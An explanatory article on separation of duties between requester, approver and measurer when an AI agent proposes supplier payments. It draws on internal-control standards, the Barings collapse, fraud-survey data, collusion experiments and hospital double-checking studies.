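# Separation of duties in automated processes: who requests, who approves and who measures

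## The three roles in an automated process

Separation of duties means dividing the critical steps of a process among different parties, so that no one party can make an error or commit fraud and also conceal it. The practice comes from the handling of money, and many accountants and auditors call it segregation of duties. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) gives a typical version in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which sets internal-control rules for federal agencies. GAO tells managers to give different people the jobs of authorizing a transaction, processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling the assets involved.

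An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as making payments or changing files, as well as producing text. A company that puts one into a payment process has to decide which jobs the agent may hold and which people may hold the others. It is easier to decide this by asking what each party can do to a proposed action, and when, than by looking at job titles. That gives three roles to keep apart: requester, approver and measurer.

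### Requester, approver and measurer

The *requester* is the person or system that initiates a proposal for an action. If an agent drafts the proposal, the person who set the agent to work is also a requester. Otherwise, a manager and the manager's own agent would look like two independent parties.

The *approver* can allow or refuse a proposed action before it takes effect. Someone who is notified of a payment only after it has been made is not an approver, and neither is someone who has no practical way to refuse it.

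The *executor*, which carries out the action, is not one of the three roles because it doesn't judge whether the action is right. In AI systems it is easy to confuse with the requester because people speak of "the agent" as a single thing. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide the agent into a language model, which does the planning, and a surrounding program called the harness, which turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back. The harness can also hold approval checkpoints, so it can be made to wait before acting, whatever the model has produced.

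*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for connecting agents to business software. When an agent's call needs approval, the system stores a complete copy of the call, sends a request to a designated approver and suspends that line of work. If the approver agrees, the system resumes from the stored copy, which keeps the details from changing between approval and execution. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reason.

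Approval can happen without execution. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) describes a trading system that checks each submitted trade against the fund's mandate, the limits on what the fund may do. The system clears trades that comply. If a trade breaches the mandate and the submitter requests an override, the system holds the trade until someone else with the right to grant overrides approves it. The deployment was not connected to an order system, so it recorded cleared trades but did not place them.

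The *measurer* establishes how well the process has worked, including its approval step. In a payment process, for example, the approver decides whether each payment should go out, and the measurer finds out how many went out that should not have. The measurer can't rely on a lack of complaints, because a month without any can mean that the approver caught every error, that there were no errors, or that nobody looked. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, addresses this problem by requiring auditors to test a control directly rather than infer that it works because no misstatements have been found.

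Other writers divide the roles differently. *Quantifying Trust* (2026), which proposes a standard for paid work by agents, has a "requestor" who creates a job, a "business agent" that executes it and, in some deployments, an evaluator who verifies delivery and settles disputes. An evaluator who rules before payment and can block it is an approver in the sense used here.

### One payment from start to finish

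Every section uses the example of a company whose AI agent proposes 1,000 supplier payments a day. Twenty of them are wrong, and each wrong one costs the company $5,000 if it goes out, so $100,000 a day is at risk. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not evidence of how often real agents err. "Wrong" covers the kinds of overpayment that GAO lists, including duplicate payments, payments to ineligible recipients and payments for goods that never arrived.

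Suppose a purchasing manager has set up an agent to process invoices and told it which suppliers to deal with. When an invoice for $5,000 of packaging comes in, the agent reads it, finds a matching purchase order and proposes payment. The manager and the agent together are the requester.

The payment software holds the proposal. The approver, an accountant in the finance department who does not report to the purchasing manager, opens the invoice, the order and the warehouse's delivery log. The log shows no delivery of packaging. If she notices this, she refuses the proposal and no payment is made. If she misses it and clicks "approve", the payment software, as executor, instructs the bank to pay. It does not check the delivery log because its role does not require it to.

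The measurer is an internal auditor who answers to neither the manager nor the accountant. Six weeks later, he draws a sample of past payments that includes this one. He asks the warehouse, learns that the packaging never came, and counts the payment as one that the approval step should have stopped. With enough such cases, he can estimate the accountant's detection rate, which is the share of wrong proposals that she refuses. If she refuses 12 of 20 wrong proposals on a given day, the rate is 60% and the company loses $40,000.

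If the purchasing manager both requests and approves a payment, any false belief that led him to request it will also lead him to approve it, and if he made the supplier up, nobody else has to see the invoice. A company can create this situation unintentionally by letting the manager approve what his own agent proposes. The agent and the manager checking it both act for the same person, even though they seem to be two separate parties.

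If the accountant has a volume target, each refusal and each minute she spends in the delivery log counts against her. She would still be right 98% of the time if she approved everything.

If the accountant also measures the results, she can count the 12 payments she refused but not the 8 she missed, because she would have refused those if she had recognized them. Even an honest report from her would omit those 8. GAO says evaluations are more objective when the reviewers have no responsibility for the activity under review. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) applies this principle to organizations made up of agents. One executive agent owns the operations and a different one owns the evidence about them, because the agents being observed should not have sole control of the system that observes them.

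The executor does not need to be as separate from the requester. It can share a machine, or even a program, with the requester, and in most agents it does. But it must be unable to act until the approver has allowed the action, and the agent must have no other way to reach the bank.

### Before the payment and after it

The accountant's check is a *preventive* control because it comes before the payment and can stop it. A *detective* control comes afterwards, to find and correct what went wrong. GAO treats timing as the main difference between the two.

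The company might also have a detective control, such as a monthly reconciliation, in which a clerk compares the list of payments with the warehouse's independently kept log to find differences. A supplier who was paid by mistake may well return the money, but the control works better the sooner the comparison happens, as GAO also notes. Suppose the company has no approver and relies on the monthly comparison alone. Even if the comparison finds every wrong payment, the agent will have sent 400 of them, worth $2 million, over 20 working days before anyone starts asking for the money back. A daily comparison would cut that to $100,000.

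GAO says preventive controls generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources, so it tells managers to consider them first and to add detective controls where a risk needs both. Where managers cannot put a preventive control in place, GAO tells them to strengthen and speed up the detective ones. Prevention matters even more when an action is hard to undo. An honest supplier can return a duplicate payment, but a fraudster has usually emptied the account by the time the payment is detected. Similarly, a file cannot be recovered after an agent deletes the only copy.

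Detective controls and measurement are easy to confuse because both can use the same comparison of the same records. The clerk who runs the reconciliation is trying to recover the company's money, while the auditor is trying to find out how much the accountant and the clerk each miss. A company that only seeks refunds may never calculate its detection rate.

### Error and fraud

Separation of duties has to guard against two kinds of wrong payment, errors and fraud. An error is unintended, as when the agent reads $5,000 on an invoice for $500 or pays the same bill twice. GAO defines fraud as obtaining something of value through willful misrepresentation. Improper payments include all fraudulent ones and many that involve no fraud. The measurer does not have to classify every wrong payment, because a court or similar body ultimately decides whether an act was fraud.

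Separation of duties guards against error by adding a second check. The accountant has not made the requester's mistake and has the delivery log in front of her, so she has a fair chance of seeing what the requester missed, and nobody is trying to stop her. But this check is the only protection. If she does not really check, or works from the same faulty summary as the agent, the error goes through.

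Separation of duties helps deter insider fraud before anyone examines an invoice. A purchasing manager who wants to pay a supplier that does not exist must either deceive the accountant or recruit her, and both are riskier than acting alone. Recruiting her is collusion, which means that separated parties cooperate to defeat the control their separation provides. GAO acknowledges that no division of duties rules out collusion, and PCAOB lists it among the inherent limitations of internal control, along with managers overriding controls.

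People who commit fraud also adapt to the checks they face. If the accountant never opens the delivery log for invoices under $6,000, a dishonest manager will submit invoices for $5,000, while errors will still occur both above and below the threshold. A detection rate measured on errors therefore probably overstates how well she would detect fraud.

Fraud by outsiders is slightly different, because a supplier who bills for packaging he never shipped needs no accomplice inside the company. The manager is honest, the agent has processed the invoice as instructed, and the accountant is one more person for the supplier to fool. She can still help, but only by checking the invoice herself.

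Agents add another complication because, as Reid and colleagues note, language models are prone to fabricating answers. If an agent fills in a delivery number that does not exist, the payment in this example counts as an error rather than fraud. But to the accountant it looks just like a forgery, because the form is complete and the number is plausible. The form may lack the signs of carelessness that reveal many human mistakes, such as a blank field or a total that does not add up.

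### Proposals faster than people can read them

None of these definitions depends on AI, and a clerk with a typewriter could be a requester. But a clerk who spends ten minutes preparing each payment cannot produce them faster than an approver who spends five minutes checking each one. The work of preparing requests kept the queue short, though nobody planned it that way, and automation removes most of that work.

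In the example, an accountant with an eight-hour day and 1,000 proposals has just under 29 seconds for each, with no breaks. If a careful check of invoice, order and delivery log takes five minutes (another invented figure), the day's proposals need about 83 hours of checking, or more than ten accountants. GAO lists the volume of payments among the risk factors for improper ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in software, where a fleet of agents can produce more code changes but the capacity to review them does not grow to match.

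How an overloaded approver will behave is partly a guess. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical filters that decide which of an agent's actions a human must review. One sends the reviewer five actions a day and the other sends five hundred. According to the paper, by the three-hundredth harmless request the reviewer is tired and primed to keep clicking "approve", so a malicious action late in the queue gets through. This is plausible, but the paper's results come from modelling, not from observing people at work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who instead switch off the approval prompts and let the agent do anything, because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

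Automation can help the approver too. GAO considers automated controls generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. A program could compare all 1,000 proposals with the delivery log in seconds and pass only the mismatches to the accountant. The process should include this check, though she would still have to judge what the log can't show, such as whether anyone needed the packaging. But whoever writes the program's matching rules decides which payments a human sees. If the purchasing manager writes them, the requester has taken over part of the approval.

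Automation also lets one person run many agents. If the manager starts ten agents like the first, the accountant has 10,000 proposals to review each day and less than three seconds for each. If the manager's instructions contain a mistake, such as an outdated account number for a supplier, all ten agents will repeat it, and their agreement may look like confirmation. If he configures an eleventh agent to approve their proposals, the records will show a requester and an approver for every payment, even though the manager held both roles.

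## How financial controls divide a payment

An accounting department would not let one clerk both request and approve payments, as the manager with eleven agents does. Accountants arrived at that rule long before software by dividing the work around any asset into four duties. *Authorization* is deciding that a transaction may go ahead. *Custody* is practical control of the asset, such as holding the keys to the warehouse or the password that releases money from the bank account. *Recording* is entering the transaction in the books. *Reconciliation* is checking the books against a bank statement or a count of the stock.

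The duties are split because an employee who wants to steal without being caught has to both take the asset and hide the loss in the books. If a warehouse keeper takes goods but somebody else keeps the stock records, the next count will fall short of the records. The bookkeeper can falsify those records but has no access to the goods.

In the supplier payment example, the approver holds authorization. The payment software has custody of the money, and so does anyone who can operate it or change its settings. The requester should hold none of the four duties, since asking for a payment ought to give no power over it. The measurer also holds none of them, because he has to test the reconciliation along with everything else.

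### A purchase from requisition to bank statement

Suppose the company's packing line is running out of boxes. The line supervisor fills in a *requisition*, an internal request for 2,000 boxes. The department head, who is responsible for the budget, approves it, but the company does not owe anyone money yet.

The purchasing manager then chooses a supplier and sends it a *purchase order* for 2,000 boxes at $2.50 each, or $5,000. The order commits the company to the purchase, so usually only the purchasing department may issue one. Copies go to the warehouse and to finance. Someone outside purchasing should maintain the list of approved suppliers and their bank details, because a purchasing manager who could add names to the list could add himself as a supplier and place orders with himself.

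When the truck arrives, a warehouse clerk counts 1,800 boxes and enters the number in the delivery log. Some companies leave the quantity off the warehouse's copy of the order so that the clerk can't copy the expected figure instead of counting.

The supplier sends an invoice for $5,000. A clerk in accounts payable, which handles suppliers' bills, performs a *three-way match*. She compares the order (what the company agreed to buy, and at what price), the delivery log (what arrived) and the invoice (what the supplier charged). The price matches, but 200 boxes are missing, so she holds the invoice or cuts the payment to $4,500. The match is useful because the three documents come from three parties who had no need to consult one another.

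It also doesn't show whether the company needed the boxes or could have bought them for $1.50, because the three documents will agree either way. Services are even harder to check. A consultant's advice never passes through the warehouse, and often the only evidence of delivery is the word of the manager who hired the consultant.

After the match, a treasurer who prepared none of the paperwork releases the money and marks the invoice as paid, so that nobody can use it to support a second payment. A bookkeeper enters the payment in the ledger. For the bank reconciliation at the end of the month, another employee, who neither releases nor records payments, gets the statement directly from the bank and compares it with the ledger line by line.

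The AI agent in the running example does not fit this sequence well. The purchasing manager issued the order and also set up the agent that checks the invoice against it. In a traditional company, finance would do that check to keep it away from the person who picked the supplier. The agent moves the check back to purchasing and leaves out the delivery log. So when the accountant opens the log before approving, she is doing the original accounts payable job, which nobody else in the process has done.

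### Three pairs of duties to keep apart

*Authorizing purchases and receiving the goods.* Suppose the purchasing manager can also sign for deliveries. He orders ten laptops from a real supplier, signs the delivery log and sells the laptops. The order, log and invoice are genuine and match. To keep anyone from looking for the laptops later, he books them as office supplies, which companies rarely count, instead of equipment, which usually gets a numbered tag. He could also order boxes from a company he secretly owns and sign for a delivery that never happens. If a warehouse clerk receives all goods, the manager needs the clerk's cooperation for either scheme.

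Suppose a treasurer who releases payments also keeps the ledger. He sends $5,000 to his own account and records it as a payment for packaging. The bank statement and the ledger both show $5,000 going out, so someone who reconciles only the amounts will find nothing wrong. Someone who also compares the payees' names will see the mismatch. The false entry is harder to detect if he invents the expense, because a supplier with a real unpaid invoice would soon call to ask for the money.

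The same pair of duties is dangerous when money comes in. Suppose a clerk who opens customers' checks and also updates their accounts steals a $5,000 check from customer A. Before A gets a reminder, she credits A's account with $5,000 that B has just paid, and a few days later she credits B's account with money from C. Accountants call this *lapping*. Each customer's account is wrong for only a few days, but the company stays $5,000 short. The clerk has to be at her desk to keep it going, because a colleague who filled in for a week would start getting calls from customers.

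*Releasing payments and reconciling the bank account.* A treasurer who does both sends himself $5,000 and nobody records it, so the ledger shows $200,000 and the bank shows $195,000. Honest reconciliations often contain gaps like this, because a deposit that the bookkeeper enters on the 31st may not reach the bank until the 2nd. The treasurer therefore lists a fictitious $5,000 "deposit in transit" to make the two balances agree, and he has to list it again next month. If someone else did the reconciliation, they would ask by about the 5th why the deposit had still not arrived.

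Collusion defeats all three separations, and researchers have run experiments on how readily people agree to it.

### How the rule entered law

Public treasuries divided these duties centuries before the term existed. The twelfth-century English Exchequer, which its treasurer Richard FitzNigel described in the *Dialogue concerning the Exchequer*, had one office to receive the sheriffs' money and another to audit their accounts. As a receipt, officials cut notches into a stick to show the amount, then split it lengthwise so each party could keep half. If either party altered its half, the two would no longer match.

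The US Congress wrote a similar division into the act that created the Treasury in 1789. The Treasurer kept the money but could pay it out only on a warrant that the Secretary had drawn, the Comptroller had countersigned and the Register had recorded.

In private business, auditors came to call the idea *internal check*. Lawrence Dicksee's manual *Auditing*, first published in 1892, treated a client's system of internal check as a way to reduce the detailed checking an auditor had to do. George Bennett's *Fraud: Its Control Through Accounts* (1930) described it as arranging the office so that each employee's ordinary work continually checks someone else's.

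A fraud at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, came to light in 1938. Its president was Philip Musica, a swindler living under a false name. One of his brothers worked in the treasurer's office, another worked in shipping, and a third ran a dummy firm that produced paperwork for a nonexistent trade in crude drugs. Members of one family thus held posts that were separate on the organization chart. About $19 million of the company's reported $87 million in assets was fictitious, and the auditors had missed it because they examined documents and did not visit the warehouses. Auditors afterwards made it normal practice to attend inventory counts and ask customers directly what they owed.

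The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, best known for banning bribes to foreign officials, also requires companies with securities registered in the US to maintain internal accounting controls. These must give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorization and are recorded properly, that people access assets only with authorization, and that someone compares the recorded assets with the real ones at reasonable intervals. These requirements correspond closely to authorization, recording, custody and reconciliation, but the act does not say that different people must do each one.

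COSO, a committee sponsored by five American accounting and finance associations, published a general framework for internal control in 1992 and revised it in 2013. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 of the Act requires managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and requires the auditors of larger companies to give their own opinion. Auditors follow the PCAOB's *AS 2201* when they form that opinion. Since the Act, a public company that lets one person order, receive and pay has risked having its auditors report the fact, in addition to the risk of theft.

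### The current US federal standard

The Federal Managers' Financial Integrity Act of 1982 requires GAO to write internal-control standards and executive branch agencies to follow them. These standards, known as the Green Book, adapt COSO's principles to government. GAO published the current edition on May 15, 2025, replacing the 2014 edition, and it took effect with fiscal year 2026. State and local governments and nonprofits may also adopt it.

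Under paragraphs 10.21 to 10.23, managers are to consider separation of duties when they design controls for business processes, so that no one holds incompatible duties. The duties to separate are authority, custody and accounting. Where separation isn't practical, for example because the office has too few people, managers are to design alternative controls, which auditors usually call compensating controls. Paragraph 11.09 applies the rule to information technology, to prevent any individual from controlling all the critical stages of a process or overriding an automated one. In the payment example, that would cover an administrator who can switch off the approval step as well as a clerk who can click through it.

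GAO's standards on separation of duties are less strict than a flat prohibition. *The Green Book*, the GAO web page that introduces the standards, distinguishes between principles, which are requirements, and attributes, which explain how to apply them. An agency must design adequate control activities, and the paragraphs on separation of duties are among the attributes that explain how.

GAO's warning about collusion, in paragraph 10.22, concerns management override, in which a manager bypasses a control that is supposed to apply to everyone. GAO says that managers can reduce this risk by separating duties but "cannot absolutely prevent it because of the risk of collusion". For example, a finance director who wants to make an improper payment needs the clerk's help if the clerk holds the bank password. But a clerk who releases the money because the director told her to may not know that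 anything is wrong. Separation can therefore fail without collusion, simply because an employee obeys, and the standard's explanation arguably understates how easily that can happen.

### Barings

Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, collapsed on February 26, 1995, because of trading losses at its Singapore subsidiary. The Board of Banking Supervision published the findings of its official inquiry that July in *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), and Kenneth Clarke, the finance minister, presented them to Parliament.

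Trading firms divide a trade much as other companies divide a purchase. The front office makes the trades. The back office processes the paperwork and should catch any discrepancy between what a trader reports and what he did. Nick Leeson, Barings' general manager in Singapore, was head trader and also ran the back office. Clarke told Parliament that this made his deception easier (Hansard, 1995).

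Leeson was making large one-sided bets on Japanese share and bond prices, but his superiors believed he was doing arbitrage, buying futures contracts on one exchange and selling matching ones on another to profit from small price differences. Done properly, arbitrage carries little risk because the two positions offset each other. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), summarising the inquiry, explains that control of the back office let him alter the number and details of his transactions and hide the losses in secret accounts. According to Kong's *Collapse of Barings*, he opened the best known of these, number 88888, in July 1992, originally to hold trades that inexperienced staff had made in error.

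Leeson could hide his losses, but he still needed cash to cover them, because exchanges demand it from traders whose positions are losing. Most of that cash had to come from London, so the London office had a chance to stop him regardless of who ran the Singapore back office. It advanced the money without independently checking the requests or trying to reconcile them with known trading positions. According to Hansard, Barings was on paper lending its clients more than £300 million for trading while holding only about £31 million of their collateral, and its managers did not ask why.

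Internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office in July and August 1994, the summer before the collapse, and recommended that Leeson, as a trader, should not be responsible for the back office. Barings did not carry out the recommendation, which the audit report had made easy to put off. The Independent's *Dutch clinch Barings deal*, a newspaper article from the week after the collapse, quotes the auditors as finding a "significant general risk" in the double role. But they accepted that he would have to stay active in both offices because the back office lacked experienced senior staff, and they worried about what would happen to profits if he left for a competitor. The external auditors in Singapore judged the subsidiary's controls for 1994 satisfactory.

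The hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. Eight weeks later they stood at £827 million, and closing out his remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia puts the group's recorded capital at around £350 million and notes that the loss at the end of 1994 might not have destroyed the bank. If Barings had given the back office to somebody else in the autumn of 1994, that person would have had some months to find the losses while the bank might still have survived them.

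It is harder to say whether he or she would have found it. The end of the story suggests that he or she might have. On February 23, 1995, Kong writes, a senior settlements clerk on loan from London noticed a discrepancy and asked Leeson about it. Leeson fled the country that night, and his colleagues found account 88888 the next day. But an auditor had also noticed a discrepancy in January, and Leeson fooled the auditors for a few weeks with an invented transaction and a doctored document.

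The inquiry attributed the collapse to other failures as well as the combined duties. It found that nobody at Barings had accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities during the whole of 1994, and that managers did not question extraordinary profits from a business they thought was nearly free of risk. Leeson declined to cooperate, legal obstacles kept some documents in Singapore, and the investigators could not establish whether he had acted alone. They did conclude that clear segregation of duties is fundamental to any effective control system, a point Barings' own auditors had raised in time for the bank to act on it.

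### What fraud examiners report

The broadest figures on workplace fraud come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body that surveys its members about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people used their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection, and the median loss was $104,000. Billing schemes, which include invoices from invented suppliers, made up 21% of the cases and had a median loss of $90,000. The median loss from tampering with checks and other payments was $114,000.

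ACFE attributes more than half of the frauds to a lack of internal controls or an override of existing ones. PBMares, an accounting firm, breaks this down into 33% for missing controls and 19% for override, and attributes another 18% to a lack of management review. Barings would fit more than one of these categories.

These percentages can't show that missing controls cause fraud, because the survey has no comparison group of companies without fraud. If 3,000 of 9,000 companies lacked proper controls, and 3% of companies suffered a fraud whether or not they had controls, examiners would investigate 270 frauds, 90 of them at companies without controls. They could then report that a third of frauds happened where controls were missing, even though the controls made no difference. An examiner who knows how a theft happened can also nearly always name a control that would have stopped it. ACFE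 acknowledges that its data do not represent all occupational fraud, and undiscovered frauds are necessarily missing. "Lack of internal controls" is also a much broader category than a failure to separate duties.

Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* lists the controls associated with the largest reductions in median loss among the fraud victims in the ACFE data. Management review ranks first, at 55%. Job rotation and mandatory vacations, which temporarily give one person's work to another, rank fifth, at 49%. That is what one would expect if schemes like lapping depend on the thief always being present. ACFE also reports a median loss of $250,000 in cases where the fraudster had refused to take vacations. However, companies that enforce vacations probably differ from the rest in other ways, such as having enough staff to cover an absence.

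ACFE's figures on collusion fit GAO's warning. Frauds with one perpetrator had a median loss of $55,000, compared with $324,000 for frauds with three or more. Separated duties may limit how much one person can steal, while a group can get around them. The difference may also arise because larger thefts need more people, or because groups more often include someone senior. Owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees, and a senior person can take more with or without accomplices.

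## What a second, independent person adds

Even an honest purchasing manager is a poor judge of the payments he requests. He wants the packaging, so he is likely to read a doubtful invoice more kindly than a stranger would. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this kind of bias in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs the same testimony from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement, one as plaintiff and the other as defendant. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards. Everyone read the same testimony, so people who already had a side probably interpreted it in that side's favor.

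The manager also tends to repeat his own mistakes. If he wrongly believes the supplier raised its prices in March, he will still believe it when he checks the invoice. Patient Safety Solutions, which publishes safety advice for hospitals, similarly says that medical staff find their own errors hard to spot because of confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see. And if the manager is stealing, checking his own request gives him a chance to alter the paperwork to hide the theft.

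A second person starts with none of these problems. She adds more if she misses different things than the first person does.

### How many errors get past two checkers

Suppose two accountants check every payment, and a payment goes out only if both approve it. Each misses a share *p* of the wrong ones. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss payments independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The share of wrong payments that both miss is then:

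*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that two independent accountants would both miss. The second term follows from the definition of correlation. If each accountant scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, each score has an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The correlation *r* is the amount by which the chance of a joint miss exceeds *p*², divided by that variance, so the excess equals *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

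In the running example, 20 payments a day are wrong. If *p* is 0.2, one accountant lets 4 of them through, which costs the company $20,000 a day. Two independent accountants both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the 20, or 0.8 payments a day ($4,000). If *r* is 0.5, they both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12 of the 20, or 2.4 payments a day ($12,000). If *r* is 1, they both miss 4 a day, as many as one accountant would, so the company gains nothing by paying the second.

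The second accountant only makes a difference on wrong payments that the first one missed. With *r* at 0.5, she misses 60% of those (0.12 divided by 0.2), even though she misses only 20% of wrong payments overall. A company that tested her alone would measure a detection rate of 80% and greatly overestimate how many of the first accountant's misses she would catch.

Two people's misses can be correlated even if they never talk to each other. Suppose 16 of the 20 wrong payments have an obvious fault, and the other 4 come with a false entry in the delivery log. Both accountants catch all 16 and miss all 4, so each has a detection rate of 80%, and *r* is 1. More accountants reading the same log would miss the same 4 payments, but someone who counted the boxes in the warehouse might catch them.

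The formula also assumes that each accountant works just as carefully with a colleague as without one. If each relaxes because the other is there, and misses 45% of wrong payments instead of 20%, then even if their misses are independent, together they let through about 4 a day (0.45 × 0.45 × 20), as many as one careful accountant would alone.

### When the two people can make a deal

With fraud, the two people can agree to overlook the same payment. Jean Tirole modeled this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) with an owner, a worker and a supervisor. The owner sees only the worker's output, which depends on both effort and conditions, so a worker in good conditions can slack off and claim they were bad. The owner hires the supervisor to find out what the conditions were. Sometimes the supervisor gets proof, and sometimes he learns nothing. He can hide proof but can't forge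 it, so when he finds that conditions were good, the worker has a reason to pay him to report that he found nothing.

Tirole's solution is for the owner to outbid the worker for the supervisor's proof. If hiding the proof is worth $1,000 to the worker, the owner can promise the supervisor slightly more than that for handing it over. Tirole showed that the owner does as well with contracts of this kind, which leave nobody a reason to collude, as with any contract that lets collusion happen. The threat of collusion still costs the owner money, because he has to pay the rewards or change the worker's contract so that there is less to gain from hiding the proof.

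Based on the model, the company could pay the accountant for catching wrong supplier payments, or cap the payments the manager can propose so that there is less to share. The reward is safe only if she can't fabricate the proof, because an accountant who earned $1,000 for every refusal would start refusing good invoices.

Tirole assumed that the worker and the supervisor can rely on each other to keep their bargain. In practice, neither can sue the other over an unpaid bribe, so it isn't obvious that they would keep such a bargain.

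In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) tested the "four eyes" rule, under which at least two people must agree before an organization acts. He had 192 people in Munich play a bribery game for ten rounds. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who took the bribe then chose whether to return the favor. Returning it cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from "the public", which meant other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. A purely selfish official would keep the bribe and not return the favor.

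In some groups one official decided alone, while in others two officials decided together and either could block the deal. If the two disagreed after a second try, they could chat by text for a minute. If that failed, the honest choice, or at least the one that hurt the briber, took effect.

Single officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47% when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they had to split it. If two officials had each independently agreed to a quarter of the deals, only about 6% would have succeeded. Correlation can't explain the difference, because the formula gives at most 25% even when *r* is 1. Being in a pair must have changed what the officials were willing to do.

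When two officials with full bribes disagreed at first, they still completed the deal 73% of the time, although the reluctant one could have blocked it by doing nothing. With split bribes, they did so 53% of the time. Of the 132 statements in the chats, 56% argued for a strategy to get more out of the briber, and only 12% mentioned the harm to others.

The result is weaker evidence against separation of duties than it appears. A deal counted as failed if an official kept the bribe and gave nothing in return, so some of the increase came from pairs keeping their side of the deal more often, which is different from being less honest. The two officials also shared the proceeds, talked to each other and stayed together for all ten rounds. Their situation differs from that of an accountant who gets nothing from the supplier and rarely speaks to the purchasing manager. Schikora's experiment is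 a closer match for a company that adds a second signature from the same team.

Other experimenters added a second person to the briber's side of a similar game. This made no difference when people played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, looked more closely at how the two people are paid. Player A rolled a die in private and reported the number. Player B saw the report, then rolled in private and reported too. If the two numbers matched, both players earned that number in euros; otherwise neither earned anything. Honest players would match in about 17% of rounds. The 20 pairs in this version reported a match in 81.5% of rounds, and half of the B players reported one in every round. People who played both roles alone reported matches in 55% of rounds.

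In another version, B earned a flat €1 per round. Matches fell to about 42% of rounds, and the amount paid out above what honest play would have cost fell by 78%. So a second person who shared in the gains went along with more lying than people did alone, and one on fixed pay went along with somewhat less, though Weisel and Shalvi did not report a direct test of the difference between fixed pay and acting alone. Even with fixed pay, matches were more than twice as frequent as honest play would produce, and some B players lied for A's benefit without gaining anything themselves. Fixing A's pay instead of B's reduced matches by almost as much, which suggests that the approver's behavior depends on the requester's incentives as well as her own. The two main versions gave similar results when repeated in Britain.

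Collusion may not require an agreement. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023) give the example of Volkswagen, where top managers deliberately ignored a fraudulent method that made cars' emissions look lower. Similarly, an approver who suspects wrongdoing and decides not to open the delivery log helps the requester, even if the two never discuss it.

### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Hospitals provide evidence on whether a second person reduces honest mistakes. Many require two nurses to verify certain medicines before one of them gives the dose. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies of this practice, only three of them of good quality, and concluded that the evidence was too weak to say that two nurses make fewer errors than one.

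Of the three good studies, one measured only how often nurses followed the rule. Another covered 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital and linked double-checking to fewer errors. In the third, a simulation, experimenters planted errors for 43 pairs of nurses to find. Of the pairs who had to double-check, a third noticed a wrong dose and all noticed a wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% of the other pairs. The differences were big, but the groups were so small that Koyama and colleagues did not count the trial as showing a significant effect. The two groups also handled different drugs, and nurses may take more care with insulin than with a sedative whatever the rules require.

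The largest trial in the review, from 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three geriatric wards in Australia. Nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when they checked alone and 2.12 when they checked in pairs. Taken at face value, these rates mean the second nurse missed about 71% of the errors a lone nurse would have made. This modest benefit is uncertain, because errors fell on all the wards during the study and the trial relied on staff to report some types of error.

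The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, agreed that good studies were scarce but urged hospitals to keep using independent double checks judiciously. The disagreement is partly about whether the checks studied were independent, since a weak result could mean that second checks don't work or that nurses weren't really doing independent ones.

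In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney shadowed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Another researcher, who did not know which doses had been double-checked, compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors. The hospital required a second check for 3,563 of the doses, and its policy was that the first nurse should not reveal any details that might influence the second. Nurses followed that policy for 36 doses, or 1%. For 92.5% of these doses, the first nurse passed on some of the information that the second was supposed to verify, such as the name of the drug. Researchers call this *priming*.

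There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 71 per 100 without one or with an incomplete one. These rates are high because they count any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the researchers still found no significant benefit from the second check, which took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. They had only 36 independent checks to study, too few to tell whether independent checking would have worked better.

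Nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check on the other 1,577 doses. They asked for one on 416, and the error rate for those doses was 29 per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. A colleague may pay closer attention when a nurse asks because she is unsure than when the request is routine. The error rate may also be lower because nurses who ask for help are more careful.

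Priming the second person raises *r* directly. If the first nurse says "five milligrams" and holds out the syringe, the second is likely to read the label as five milligrams. The purchasing agent primes the accountant in the same way if it sends her a summary of the invoice instead of the invoice itself.

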